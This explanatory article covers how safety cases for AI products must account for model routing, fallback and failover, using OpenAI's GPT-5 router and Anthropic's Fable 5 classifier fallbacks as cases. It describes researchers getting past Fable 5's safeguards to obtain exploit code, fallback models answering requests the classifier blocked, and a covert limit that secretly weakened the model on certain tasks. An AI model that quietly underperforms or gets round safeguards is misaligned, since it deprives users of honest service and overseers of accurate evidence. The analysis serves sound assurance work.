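# Model routing and provider fallback: how a safety case can cover every model that may answer

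## What a safety case covers, and what changes when the model can vary

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is what engineers call an assurance case, applied to safety. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations write safety cases for their regulators. Since 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

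Model routing means choosing which AI model will answer each request. Provider fallback means passing a request to another model, sometimes another company's, when the first one declines it or fails. Both help to save money or keep a service running. They also complicate safety cases, because a developer usually writes a safety case about one model in one setting, while any of several models may answer a question typed into a product with a router.

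### The parts of the argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which limits the claim of safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". That limit applies throughout the argument and is easiest to see in a diagram.

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for safety engineers. The main claim goes at the top, for instance that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Engineers divide it into smaller claims, often one for each hazard, until they can support each claim with a piece of evidence. In the standard's example, one low-level claim is that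 the engineers have eliminated a certain hazard, and the evidence is a formal verification, a mathematical check of the design. Another is that a second hazard will occur with a probability below one in a million per year. Engineers also record the assumptions they leave unsupported, which in this example is that they have identified all the hazards.

The top claim has context boxes beside it. One defines the control system, and another states its operating role. According to SCSC, a claim can be true only in a specified context, and that context applies to the entire argument beneath the claim. The single box that defines the system therefore determines which system every test result at the bottom is about.

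It is unclear how much that box commits its author to. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, found three possible readings of the box with the control system definition. The author may be asserting that the system, as people operate it, matches the definition, or only identifying the system under discussion, or pointing the reader to a document with the details. Only the first reading makes a claim that could be false, so only it gives a reviewer something to check. Yet Graydon concluded that the 2011 version of the notation's rules excluded this reading, because under those rules authors were not supposed to use context for information that supports the validity of a claim.

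The confusion can cause practical harm. Graydon imagines a reviewer who reads the box as a limit on scope and sees nothing to verify. A second reader finds a statement in the referenced document about how the system will operate, and wrongly assumes that the reviewer has verified it.

Graydon's remedy is to use context boxes only to define terms and to make anything that could be false a claim with its own support. For example, a revised argument for an insulin pump defines the pump as the device in the design document "as shipped to wholesalers", which leaves later changes to be addressed separately. Hawkins and colleagues had addressed them explicitly in an earlier version of the argument. They acknowledged that a patient might alter the pump, but argued that patients are generally responsible and that checks inside the pump would very probably reveal tampering. In an AI product with a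 router, the operator's own software makes the alteration, which may last for one answer and which the user may never notice.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that energy, petrochemical and transport companies had traditionally shown safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics doubted that these rules led developers to assess their systems comprehensively, and this dissatisfaction helped safety cases spread. Critics of safety cases argue that they can give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write or review.

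Buhl and colleagues say a safety case for a frontier AI system should include objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. In their sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They expect early safety cases to argue that the system is not capable enough to do serious harm. For more capable systems, the developer would have to argue that control measures prevent the harm, that the system reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified that it will behave well.

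The scope serves as the context box. It should specify the system's architecture, training and safeguards, and how people will access it. It should also list which later changes the case already covers and which require an updated case. Buhl and colleagues give further fine-tuning and wider access as examples. A developer plans and can date such changes, so someone can reopen the case first, whereas a router can change the system between two questions from the same user.

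By 2026 company policies included safety cases, though unevenly. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, ties a safety case to "a particular training or deployment context", and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) counts sensitivity to context among the established norms that general-purpose models must still meet. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a safety case to the risk assessment when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and assesses a later version if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Its assessors may also consider the chance that somebody circumvents or deactivates a safeguard, so the framework can account for a missing filter. But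 both conditions for a fresh assessment concern growth in capability between versions of a model, so a weaker substitute, or one from another vendor, would not meet them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concerns training runs rather than finished products. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Outside review of safety cases is also new. Barrett (2026) applied a recognised assurance method to Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of scheming, or covertly working against its developers, and found important concerns. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification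 of safety claims and the absence of safety evidence before release.

Feakins and colleagues think that the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the practice. In older industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until they decommission the system. AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made at release, that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft did not crash. Their criticism applies even more to a product that runs on several models, because routing rules, time limits and the list of backup providers are also design decisions, and the people who make them may work for a different company from the one that tested the model.

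### Configurations, and why they change

Whoever tests a model also tests its surroundings. A *serving configuration* is everything that determines one answer:

- the version of the model;
- the host, meaning the company or platform that runs the model, which need not be the one that trained it;
- the numerical precision of the calculations, and the decoding settings, which govern how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities;
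- the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model;
- the filters and the tools;
- the conversation so far.

The *nominal configuration* is the tested serving configuration that the safety case describes. The *reachable set* contains every serving configuration that the product can use to answer a request, including those it uses only during a fault. The reachable set is harder to write down than the nominal configuration, because it depends on what each piece of software does when the next one fails to respond.

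Some variation is deliberate and constant. A *router* is a component that chooses which model answers each request, often sending easy questions to a cheap model. Because the router acts on every request, ordinary testing of the whole product will soon include its usual choices.

A *fallback* runs a request on another model after the first one declines it or fails. Suppose a safeguard, such as a classifier that flags questions about dangerous chemistry, declines the requests. The second model then receives exactly the requests that the safeguard flagged, so its average behaviour over all traffic is a poor guide to how it will handle them.

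*Failover* is a fallback triggered by a service fault, such as an outage, a time-out or a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a host accepts in a given period). Whether it happens depends much more on when a request is sent than on its topic. Tests run on a quiet day may never trigger a failover, but an outage a month later may send all the traffic to the backup at once.

### An assistant with ten configurations

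For example, an assistant might route each question to a large or a small model, both from vendor A and each available at two hosts. When vendor A's models are unreachable, the assistant fails over to a single model from vendor B. A filter checks each answer before the user sees it, but if the check exceeds a time limit, the software delivers the answer unchecked.

Two models, each at two hosts, make four endpoints, and vendor B's model adds a fifth. Each endpoint can answer with or without the filter, which gives ten configurations.

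| Endpoint | Filter runs | Filter times out |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A, large model, first host | 1 (nominal) | 2 |
| Vendor A, large model, second host | 3 | 4 |
| Vendor A, small model, first host | 5 | 6 |
| Vendor A, small model, second host | 7 | 8 |
| Vendor B's model | 9 | 10 |

The safety case specifies configuration 1. How much of it applies to other configurations depends on its argument. If the argument is that vendor A's large model lacks some dangerous ability, it doesn't apply to vendor B's model. If the argument relies on the filter, it fails in every even-numbered configuration, including configuration 2, which has the same model and host that the testers used.

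There are ten possible configurations for one answer, but earlier answers in a conversation help determine later ones. A conversation of three turns can follow 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences, even without counting differences in what the user types. Only one of them stays in configuration 1 throughout. An operator can reduce the number with *sticky routing*, which sends later requests in a conversation to the model or server that handled an earlier one. If the endpoint never changed within a conversation and only the filter could be on or off at each turn, 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 sequences would remain. Even with sticky routing, a conversation must move to another host or stop when its host goes down.

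These counts don't show how likely each sequence is, and most of the thousand may be very rare. But even if only a small share of answers comes from other configurations, a larger share of conversations can be affected. If 95 per cent of answers came from configuration 1, independently at each turn, about one in seven three-turn conversations would include at least one answer from another configuration (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143). Real faults cluster in time, so the same share of answers would affect fewer conversations, but more turns in each.

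Now let the evidence for configuration 1 be as good as anyone could wish. Write *R* for the reachable set, *p*(*c*) for the share of answers that come from configuration *c*, and *r*(*c*) for the rate of seriously harmful answers among the requests that actually reach *c*. The rate for the whole product is

$$\sum_{c \in R} p(c)\, r(c).$$

The tests estimate *r*(1), one term of the sum. Suppose the estimate is one harmful answer in 100,000, and configuration 1 gives 99 per cent of all answers. It then contributes just under one in 100,000 to the total. The other one per cent of answers could contribute anything from nothing to one in 100, which is a thousand times the rate found in testing. The upper end is implausible, because every answer from the backups would have to be harmful. But that judgement depends on a belief about the other nine configurations, which does not come from the tests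 of configuration 1.

So evidence about the nominal configuration supports a claim about the product only with a further premise that links that configuration to the rest of the reachable set. An objective like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch needs this premise, because a limit on deaths per year applies to everything the deployment does in that year, whichever model answers. On Graydon's account of context, the premise belongs among the claims, where a reviewer will look for its support. The premise might be that the other configurations are no more dangerous, that each has passed its own tests, or that the product will refuse to answer rather than use them. Engineers who sell one design in many variants already have methods for arguing about all the variants together.

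## OpenAI's GPT-5: a router over separately tested models

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chooses among several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the arrangement and its safety tests. A fast model answers most questions, and a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, handles the harder ones. The router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, a mini version of each model takes over.

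Developers who build products on GPT-5 don't have to use the router. At launch, the software developer Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-5* that they call a particular model directly through the API, OpenAI's interface for other companies' software. They can therefore write a safety case for one fixed model. In ChatGPT, paying subscribers could select the reasoning model by hand, but the automatic setting left the choice to OpenAI.

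### Why OpenAI routes requests

OpenAI introduced the router partly to simplify ChatGPT, which had accumulated a long menu of models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present GPT-5 as a "single auto-switching system" in place of that menu. Routing also saves time and computing power, because easy questions don't need the slower model.

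Researchers whom Goldman interviewed gave further reasons to expect routing to last. Jiaxuan You of the University of Illinois said it lets companies keep using older models. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, pointed out that a company can upgrade one part of a routed system without disturbing the rest. Such upgrades complicate a safety case because the product keeps its name while part of it changes.

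*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) similarly complains that OpenAI's presentation makes the definition of "model" unclear, because the public now counts routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning options as part of the model. An engineer who wrote "GPT-5" in the context box of a safety case might mean one model, the whole family, or the family and its router.

The last of these meanings also changes over time. OpenAI continuously trains the router on data from real use, including when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and how often answers prove correct. The same question can therefore go to the reasoning model one month and the fast model the next, even if neither model has changed. None of the three listed signals measures harm, though OpenAI may use others.

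### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI reported its test scores model by model. The card's main text focuses on the fast model, gpt-5-main, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking.

| Model | When it answers | Where its safety results appear |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Most questions in ChatGPT | Main text |
| gpt-5-thinking | Harder questions, or on request | Main text, including most outside testing |
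| gpt-5-main-mini | After a usage limit | Appendix |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | After a usage limit, or through the API | Appendix, with some results in the main text |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Through the API only | Appendix, with some factual-accuracy results in the main text |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | When a subscriber selects it | Mostly inferred from gpt-5-thinking |

The appendix covers four standard tests: requests for forbidden content, a harder set of long conversations resembling real use, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and harmful requests that include images. The models that take over at a usage limit got much less scrutiny than the ones they replace. OpenAI's tests for deception compared gpt-5-thinking with an older reasoning model, and over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours examining the risks of gpt-5-thinking.

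The last model in the table, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is gpt-5-thinking with extra computation running in parallel. OpenAI judged the safety results for gpt-5-thinking to be "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not repeat those tests. It measured the pro setting's biological capabilities separately, because parallel computation can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI therefore treated evidence from one configuration as good enough for another on some hazards but not on others.

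None of the scores is for the routed system as a whole. The closest thing to such a score comes from a two-week exercise in which two outside groups attacked ChatGPT with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model is likely to read, such as web pages or emails. The groups looked for weaknesses in the product rather than in one model, and reported 47 findings, of which OpenAI counted ten as notable. OpenAI also had people test its safeguards end to end in the finished product. These tests can expose faults in how the parts fit together, but they don't measure how often the routed system gives harmful answers across the traffic it handles.

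A safety case cannot assume that falling back to a mini version always reduces capability. In simulated attacks on computer networks, gpt-5-thinking-mini outperformed the larger gpt-5-thinking and, when given hints, became the first model to complete a scenario involving an online shop. OpenAI thinks the likely cause is a difference in how the two models construct solutions, since the larger model's runs were typically shorter. It judged that neither model came close to a serious cyber risk. On prompts written by biologists to extract dangerous information, the smaller model gave a safe response slightly more often, 93.6 per cent of the time against 92.1 per cent for the larger one.

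The router may also determine which safeguards apply. OpenAI treats gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and built a two-stage monitor for it. A quick classifier picks out conversations about biology, then a second model judges whether the content is dangerous and can block it. OpenAI says this monitor runs on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but does not mention gpt-5-main. If gpt-5-main has no such monitor, routing a biology question to it removes a layer of protection. That could be acceptable if gpt-5-main lacks the relevant ability, but the safety case would need a separate argument, with its own evidence, to show this.

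### The harm rate of a routed system

Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to 2 per cent of risky requests and model B to 20 per cent. If the router sends 90 per cent of risky requests to A and the rest to B, the system's rate is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%.$$

If the router sends 90 per cent of risky traffic to B, the system's rate is 18.2 per cent. The models and their scores are the same in both cases. Every ten percentage points of risky traffic moved from A to B add 1.8 points to the rate.

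The general formula is the earlier sum over configurations, now taken over models and restricted to risky requests. If $q(m)$ is the share of them that the router sends to model $m$, and $h(m)$ the share of those particular requests that $m$ answers harmfully, the system's harm rate is

$$H = \sum_m q(m)\, h(m).$$

Calculating $H$ from a system card poses two problems. The first is estimating $q$. Shares of overall traffic are no substitute for it, because risky requests may differ from ordinary ones in length, wording or apparent difficulty. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of press coverage, reports that free users' use of reasoning models rose from less than 1 per cent to 7 per cent under the router. The share of dangerous requests that reached a reasoning model could have been much higher or lower.

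The other problem is $h$. A published score is a model's average over a set of test prompts that every model received. In the product, each model receives only the requests the router sends it, and the router sorts requests by features that may also affect how likely a model is to fail.

Suppose, for example, that 900 of 1,000 risky requests are plainly worded and 100 are disguised as something innocent. Model A never fails on the plain ones and fails on 20 per cent of the disguised ones, which gives its average of 2 per cent. Model B fails on 15 per cent of the plain ones and 65 per cent of the disguised ones, which gives its average of 20 per cent. The router sends 900 requests to A and 100 to B, as in the first calculation.

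If the disguised requests look like easy everyday questions, the router may send all 100 of them to B. B then gives 65 harmful answers and A gives none, so the system's rate is 6.5 per cent. If B gets 100 plain requests instead, it gives 15 harmful answers and A gives 20, so the rate is 3.5 per cent. The averages give 3.8 per cent in both cases. They would be reliable if the router assigned requests at random, but it chooses a model based on the request.

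A developer can still get an upper limit on the failure rate that holds however the router behaves, by running every model on each test request and counting the highest failure rate that any of them shows on that request. In the example, B is worse on both kinds of request, so the limit is 20 per cent. An outsider who has only the published averages can add them to get a looser limit of 22 per cent, because the chance that the chosen model fails can't exceed the sum of all the models' chances of failing.

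In OpenAI's tests on jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output 99.5 per cent of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4 per cent, giving failure rates of 0.5 and 6.6 per cent. If these averages held for the requests each model received, a router that sent 90 per cent of such prompts to gpt-5-thinking and the rest to gpt-5-main would have a failure rate of about 1.1 per cent. Reversing those shares would raise it to about 6 per cent. However the router chose between the two models, the failure rate on the test prompts could not exceed 7.1 per cent, the sum of their separate rates. Including the mini versions would raise that limit. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and it does not cover conversations in which one model continues from another's answer.

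### A fault on the first day

The router failed almost immediately. Altman wrote on 8 August that it had been out of service for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). In the same post, he said OpenAI was adjusting the router's "decision boundary" so that users would get the right model more often, and would make it clearer which model was answering (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

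Altman did not say where the requests went during the fault. The complaint suggests that fewer of them reached the reasoning model. If so, a larger share went to the model with the worse jailbreak scores. A day after the system card was published, the fault had already changed which requests went to which model, and OpenAI was deliberately changing this again. Every score in the card was still correct for the model it described.

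### Sensitive conversations

A few weeks later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon use the router as a safeguard. The router would send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist attempts to manipulate them.

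By 28 September OpenAI was testing the new routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models temporarily, on a per-message basis, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reported that users had also identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name that is not among the models in the August system card.

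On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the model now did "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on such conversations, and that they would instead be routed to Instant, which answers sooner. A safety case that relied on the September arrangement would have needed a new argument after about a month.

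On 27 October, OpenAI published evidence for the update in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a test about delusions, psychosis and mania, the August version of GPT-5 Instant avoided forbidden output in 27.3 per cent of cases and the October version in 92.6 per cent. On a test about emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the figure rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores do not represent ordinary conversations.

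This large improvement makes the new destination much easier to defend than the old fast model would have been. But the addendum compares only the two versions of Instant and gives no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so readers can't check the claim of equal performance that the rerouting depended on. It also doesn't report how often the router recognises a person in distress. If the router misses one, the conversation stays with whichever model the user already had, possibly an older one with none of the October training.

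### From automatic switching to a menu

OpenAI then gradually withdrew the router that had been central to the launch. On 11 December 2025 it stopped automatically switching users of the Free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, to reasoning models. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching for the time being. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* treated it as a concession to people who expect fast answers. The summary of press coverage mentioned earlier reports that the router had reduced the number of daily users.

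On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. It also unintentionally shortened a third setting, Extended, which it restored on 4 February. For those 25 days, users could select the same model at the same setting and get less reasoning than before, though no router was involved.

In March, OpenAI made automatic switching an option inside a configuration menu, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Enterprise customers could also have the automatic setting use GPT-5.4 mini by default, so the same label could lead to different models in different workplaces. OpenAI changed the fallback model to GPT-5.3 Instant Mini in April and to GPT-5.5 Instant Mini in July. Neither appeared in the menu. Users, and any outside tester working in ChatGPT, could reach them only by exhausting a usage limit.

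On 14 September 2026 OpenAI retired automatic switching from fast answers to reasoning for Plus and Pro users as well. These users now choose how long ChatGPT should think. As of late October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists four levels, from Instant to Extra High, that all run on one model, GPT-6 Sol, when a subscriber selects GPT-6. A fifth level, Pro, uses the stronger GPT-6 Astra, and not every plan includes every level. This comes close to the single model that OpenAI promised at the GPT-5 launch, but each thinking level is still a different serving configuration and may behave differently in a safety test.

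Some automatic choices remain. Business workspaces still have a setting that lets ChatGPT think longer when a user has selected Instant. On the $200 Pro plan, subscribers who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance are automatically moved to GPT-5.6 Thinking, a model from the previous generation. For the ordinary thinking levels, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" after a limit, which is too vague for outsiders to list the reachable set. Its pages also give different defaults for free users. The default is GPT-6 Luna in the release notes for 7 October but GPT-5.6 Luna in the later guide to models, perhaps because one page was out of date.

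The September notice also says that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". The Plus and Pro plans no longer have the everyday router, which mostly handled harmless questions, but ChatGPT can still switch sensitive requests to another model. The notice does not say which model.

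## Anthropic's Claude: fallback to a weaker model as a safeguard

Anthropic routes dangerous-looking requests to a weaker model, which can do less with them, whereas OpenAI routed sensitive conversations to a reasoning model that it expected to handle them better. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two names for the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

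Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers, which the company deliberately set to block requests that were probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones would get past. For people whose harmless requests are blocked, an answer from Opus 4.8 is more useful than a refusal.

In the first weeks, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic suspended them for all users, then restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's own tests had confirmed that Opus 4.8 could find the same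 vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. A blocked user might therefore still get the answer after the switch, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevented it.

Anthropic considered this acceptable because the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Still, the classifiers support only the claim that the public gets no more help in these fields than Opus 4.8 can give. Flagged requests may still be answered, so the case for Fable 5 also depends on whatever argument made Opus 4.8 acceptable.

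### How often the fallback model answers

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions rather than answers, and the rate can vary widely between users. For example, if security specialists accounted for 2 per cent of sessions, and the classifiers triggered in 80 per cent of theirs and 3.4 per cent of everyone else's, the overall rate would still be just under 5 per cent. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns people with cybersecurity tasks to expect "high fallback rates".

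The figure is also out of date. The July classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, while later revisions reduced false positives.

### The hidden limit of June 2026

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that did not switch models. When asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic had made it less effective at these tasks. The original *System Card* said this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". It justified the safeguard by saying that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

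Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and policy experts protested within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

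Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable would become "a bit dumb" when medical researchers reached the AI part of their work.

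Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can be narrower, which it said had allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. From then on, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic revised the system card to match. Willison welcomed the openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category, which would also be necessary to meet Howard's and Neyshabur's objections.

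The worry about probing was reasonable, because an attacker who sees a fallback knows that a classifier has fired, and the API also returns the policy area. In June, Anthropic did not charge for a refusal that arrived before any output. By September, it charged for such refusals in three categories, including frontier model development, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

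For a safety case, though, the hidden limit was worse than any visible switch, because a weakened answer still came from Fable 5 and the user had no sign that anything had changed. An outside evaluator could not have told those answers from the rest. The 0.03 per cent figure would have done little to reassure someone testing whether Fable 5 could accelerate AI research, because such a test consists largely of the requests that the safeguard targeted.

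### Where flagged requests go

Anthropic has changed the routing several times since launch. The autumn entries below come from help pages and developer documentation that cite measurements from September 2026.

| Model and date | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Frontier model development | Extraction of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Weakened Fable 5 at launch, then Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
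| Fable 5 and 5.1, autumn 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Falls back, model not specified | May fall back in the apps; no recommended fallback in the API |
| Opus 5, autumn 2026 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Not specified | Not specified |

The last column covers distillation, Anthropic's term for attempts to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Anthropic's help page and API documentation conflict on how Fable 5.1 handles these attempts. The help page lists distillation among the requests that may fall back, but in the API documentation, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt rather than retry.

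Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps the same basic design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists fallback destinations only for those two fields, and only for "most Claude applications".

The biology column shows how Anthropic matches routing to each model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. It therefore answers biology questions itself, with safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so some of its requests fall back to Opus 5. A model can therefore be the fallback for one hazard and need a fallback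 for another. Opus 5 answers biology requests that fall back from Fable 5.1, but its own riskier cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8.

Both the boundary of a category and the model that receives its requests can change. At first, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that a narrower classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic updated the classifier in its apps and on its developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. In the meantime, Fable 5 could answer a biology question on one host while the same question was blocked or passed to another model on a different host. A safety case that relies on the classifier therefore has to specify the host and date as well as the model.

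### What happens inside the API

A developer who calls Claude through the API gets no fallback without asking for one. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the process, which runs as follows when the developer has enabled it:

1. A classifier declines the request, either before the model has written anything or partway through the answer.
2. The API records the policy category: cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, extraction of reasoning, or a general category for other harms. Some refusals have no category.
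3. The API runs the request on another model, provided that one is allowed and available.
4. The application receives one response, with a record of which model answered.

Without a fallback, the process stops at the second step and the application receives a refusal. The refusal arrives as a successful web response, so an operator who monitors only errors will not notice it. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the difference between the two counts.

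If developers set the `fallbacks` option to "default", Anthropic picks the second model based on the category and the model requested. Anthropic can change its recommendations, so the models that may answer can change while the developer's code stays the same. Its machine-readable model list does not include the routing for each model. Developers can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. Anthropic suggests this for developers who want to keep to a model that their application has "qualified". A safety case that lists its configurations needs the named list, because the default lets Anthropic choose some of them.

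Developers have few fallback models to choose from. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted targets for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5, from a smaller line of models, only to Sonnet 5. Each entry in a fallback list must be different, so none of these models can yet have a full list of three. UK AISI's documentation for its testing software gave Opus 4.8 as the only permitted target for Fable 5, before Anthropic added Opus 5. A developer can also change the length limit, reasoning settings and speed for each fallback attempt, so the fallback may differ from the original configuration in more than the model.

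These limits apply to retries that Anthropic runs on its servers or gives a billing credit for. Developers who write their own retry code can send the refused request to any model, including another company's.

Only a classifier's decision triggers the server's fallback. If Fable is overloaded, has reached a rate limit or has a server error, the application receives the error. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its limit, the API returns the original refusal. In both cases the system *fails closed*: it returns an error or a refusal when no assessed configuration is available. This makes the reachable set much easier to describe, because an outage cannot bring in a new model unless the developer's own software does so. But a service with many refusals may stop answering flagged requests when demand is highest.

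Fable can also refuse a request without a classifier. Anthropic's billing guide distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks, and they do not trigger a fallback. A classifier may therefore intercept a harmful request that Fable would have refused and pass it to a model that will answer it. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 measured slightly less aligned with its fallbacks than alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Fable would have refused.

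The response records the switch in three places. One field identifies the model that produced the returned message. A marker in the text shows where the switch occurred, which models were involved, and which category caused it. A third field lists each attempt, including those the classifiers declined. Investigators need all three because each can mislead when read alone. For example, if the switch comes partway through an answer that the application is displaying live, the start of the response has already identified the model as Fable, and only the later records identify Opus.

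### More configurations than models

Fable 5.1 and its one permitted fallback can each answer alone, and several details of the handoff create configurations beyond these two.

When an application streams an answer, it displays the text as the model writes it. If a classifier intervenes partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the text Fable has already written. If the application instead waits for the complete answer, the API leaves out Fable's unfinished text and Opus 4.8 starts afresh. Developers usually decide whether to stream based on speed, but the decision also determines whether a fallback answer can contain text from both models.

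The safeguard works by substituting a weaker model. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output after an ordinary refusal, but in a streamed fallback Opus 4.8 builds on what Fable has already written. If Fable has written the difficult part, such as a plan of approach, Opus 4.8 may only need to fill in the rest, and the result could be more capable than anything Opus 4.8 would write alone. A test in which Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions from the beginning would not cover such answers.

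A developer who retries a refused request manually can sometimes ask the second model to continue the unfinished answer, which avoids repeating completed tool calls such as web searches. If the API rejects that request, Anthropic's sample code resends the original request, and the second model starts over. The same refusal can therefore lead to a continued answer or a new one, depending on an error the user never sees.

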